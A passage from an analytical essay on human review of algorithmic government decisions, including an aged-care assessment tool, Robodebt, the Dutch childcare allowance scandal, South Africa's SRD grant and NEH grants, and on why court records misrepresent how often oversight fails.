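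The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributes wrong results to what assessors enter. In August 2026 the department introduced a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment (The Medical Republic, *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*). An assessor who ticked "walks without help" by mistake could correct the answer and get a new result. The function would not help a person whose answers were all recorded correctly if the formula gave too little weight to, say, confusion at night. An assessor who wanted to help that person might be tempted to exaggerate some other difficulty, much as Polish counsellors steered their answers towards the profile they wanted.

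It is reasonable to argue for a fixed result because it treats people with the same answers alike, wherever they live and whoever assesses them, and because reviewers in experiments have often overturned good recommendations. But the argument requires evidence that the formula is more accurate than the assessors' corrections would be. Reports that people received less support than they already had show that some were dissatisfied with their results, but do not establish how often the tool was wrong. Having several clinicians independently assess a sample of cases would help to establish the error rate.

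In June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, championed a bill to restore the override, according to HelloCare (2026).

### What better-trained reviewers could have changed

One way to sort these cases is to imagine an official who reads everything, knows the rules and never gets tired, but has the same information, powers and instructions as the real one. If the imagined official would have decided differently, the real one probably overlooked something or did not know the rules. Mrs Doran's case is an example, because the letter was in the file and the official had the power to award the grant. *SCHUFA* is not in the table because the court ruled on what counts as a decision, not on whether the score was right.

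| Case | What a perfect reviewer could have noticed | What would still have stopped her |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | That averaging invents income in fortnights without work | An unlawful method that senior officials kept in use |
| Dutch childcare allowance | That a small gap led to a huge repayment, but not that nationality had raised the score | A harsh rule that the courts upheld, and no reasons for the score |
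| SRD grant | That a deposit might not be income | Appeals that excluded new evidence |
| NEH grants | That many explanations did not fit the projects | No power over the final list |
| Aged-care tool | That a funding level was too low for the person | No power to change the result |

In at least three of these cases, someone noticed what was wrong. Taylor, the Dutch legal adviser and McDonald each told people with more power, who carried on anyway. A course on automation bias would have taught these three little that they needed, and would not have made anyone listen to them.

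Management pressure also contributed, though it is harder to separate from the rules it produced. The Australian government presented Robodebt as a way to save money. South Africa's social development department said it had introduced the bank check to stay within a budget for 10.5 million people, but only 5.2 million qualified under the new rules. At NEH, Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". His colleague later testified that this was a tactic to speed things up.

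Pressure can also cause failures of attention, and the two are rarely easy to separate in the inquiries. Better training might have helped some people, such as a Robodebt recipient who reached an officer willing to look for payslips, but it could not have made income averaging lawful for those who never spoke to an officer.

### Which failures reach a court

These cases are not evidence that inattention is rare. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament have a reason to investigate a bad rule because it harms thousands of people in the same way. When an official overlooks a letter, the one person harmed may never find out.

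Court cases can give a very distorted picture of how common different failures are. Suppose 100 agencies use automated recommendations. Five apply an unlawful rule, and the other 95 have officials who often miss errors. If four of the five and two of the 95 end up in court, two-thirds of the court cases involve unlawful rules, although only 5% of the agencies have one.

The sample is also limited to people who are able to complain. National associations of scholars and writers sued over the NEH grants, and two organisations backed by a legal clinic brought the South African case. Offices where reviewers quietly correct mistakes produce no judgments, so court records can't show how often human oversight works. The records also don't provide catch rates or false-alarm rates, because a judge can decide whether an agency acted lawfully without knowing what share of errors its staff found.

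Some failures probably stay hidden even when a case reaches court. If the judge in the NEH case had accepted the first 27 documents as complete, the record would have contained no sign that anyone had used ChatGPT.
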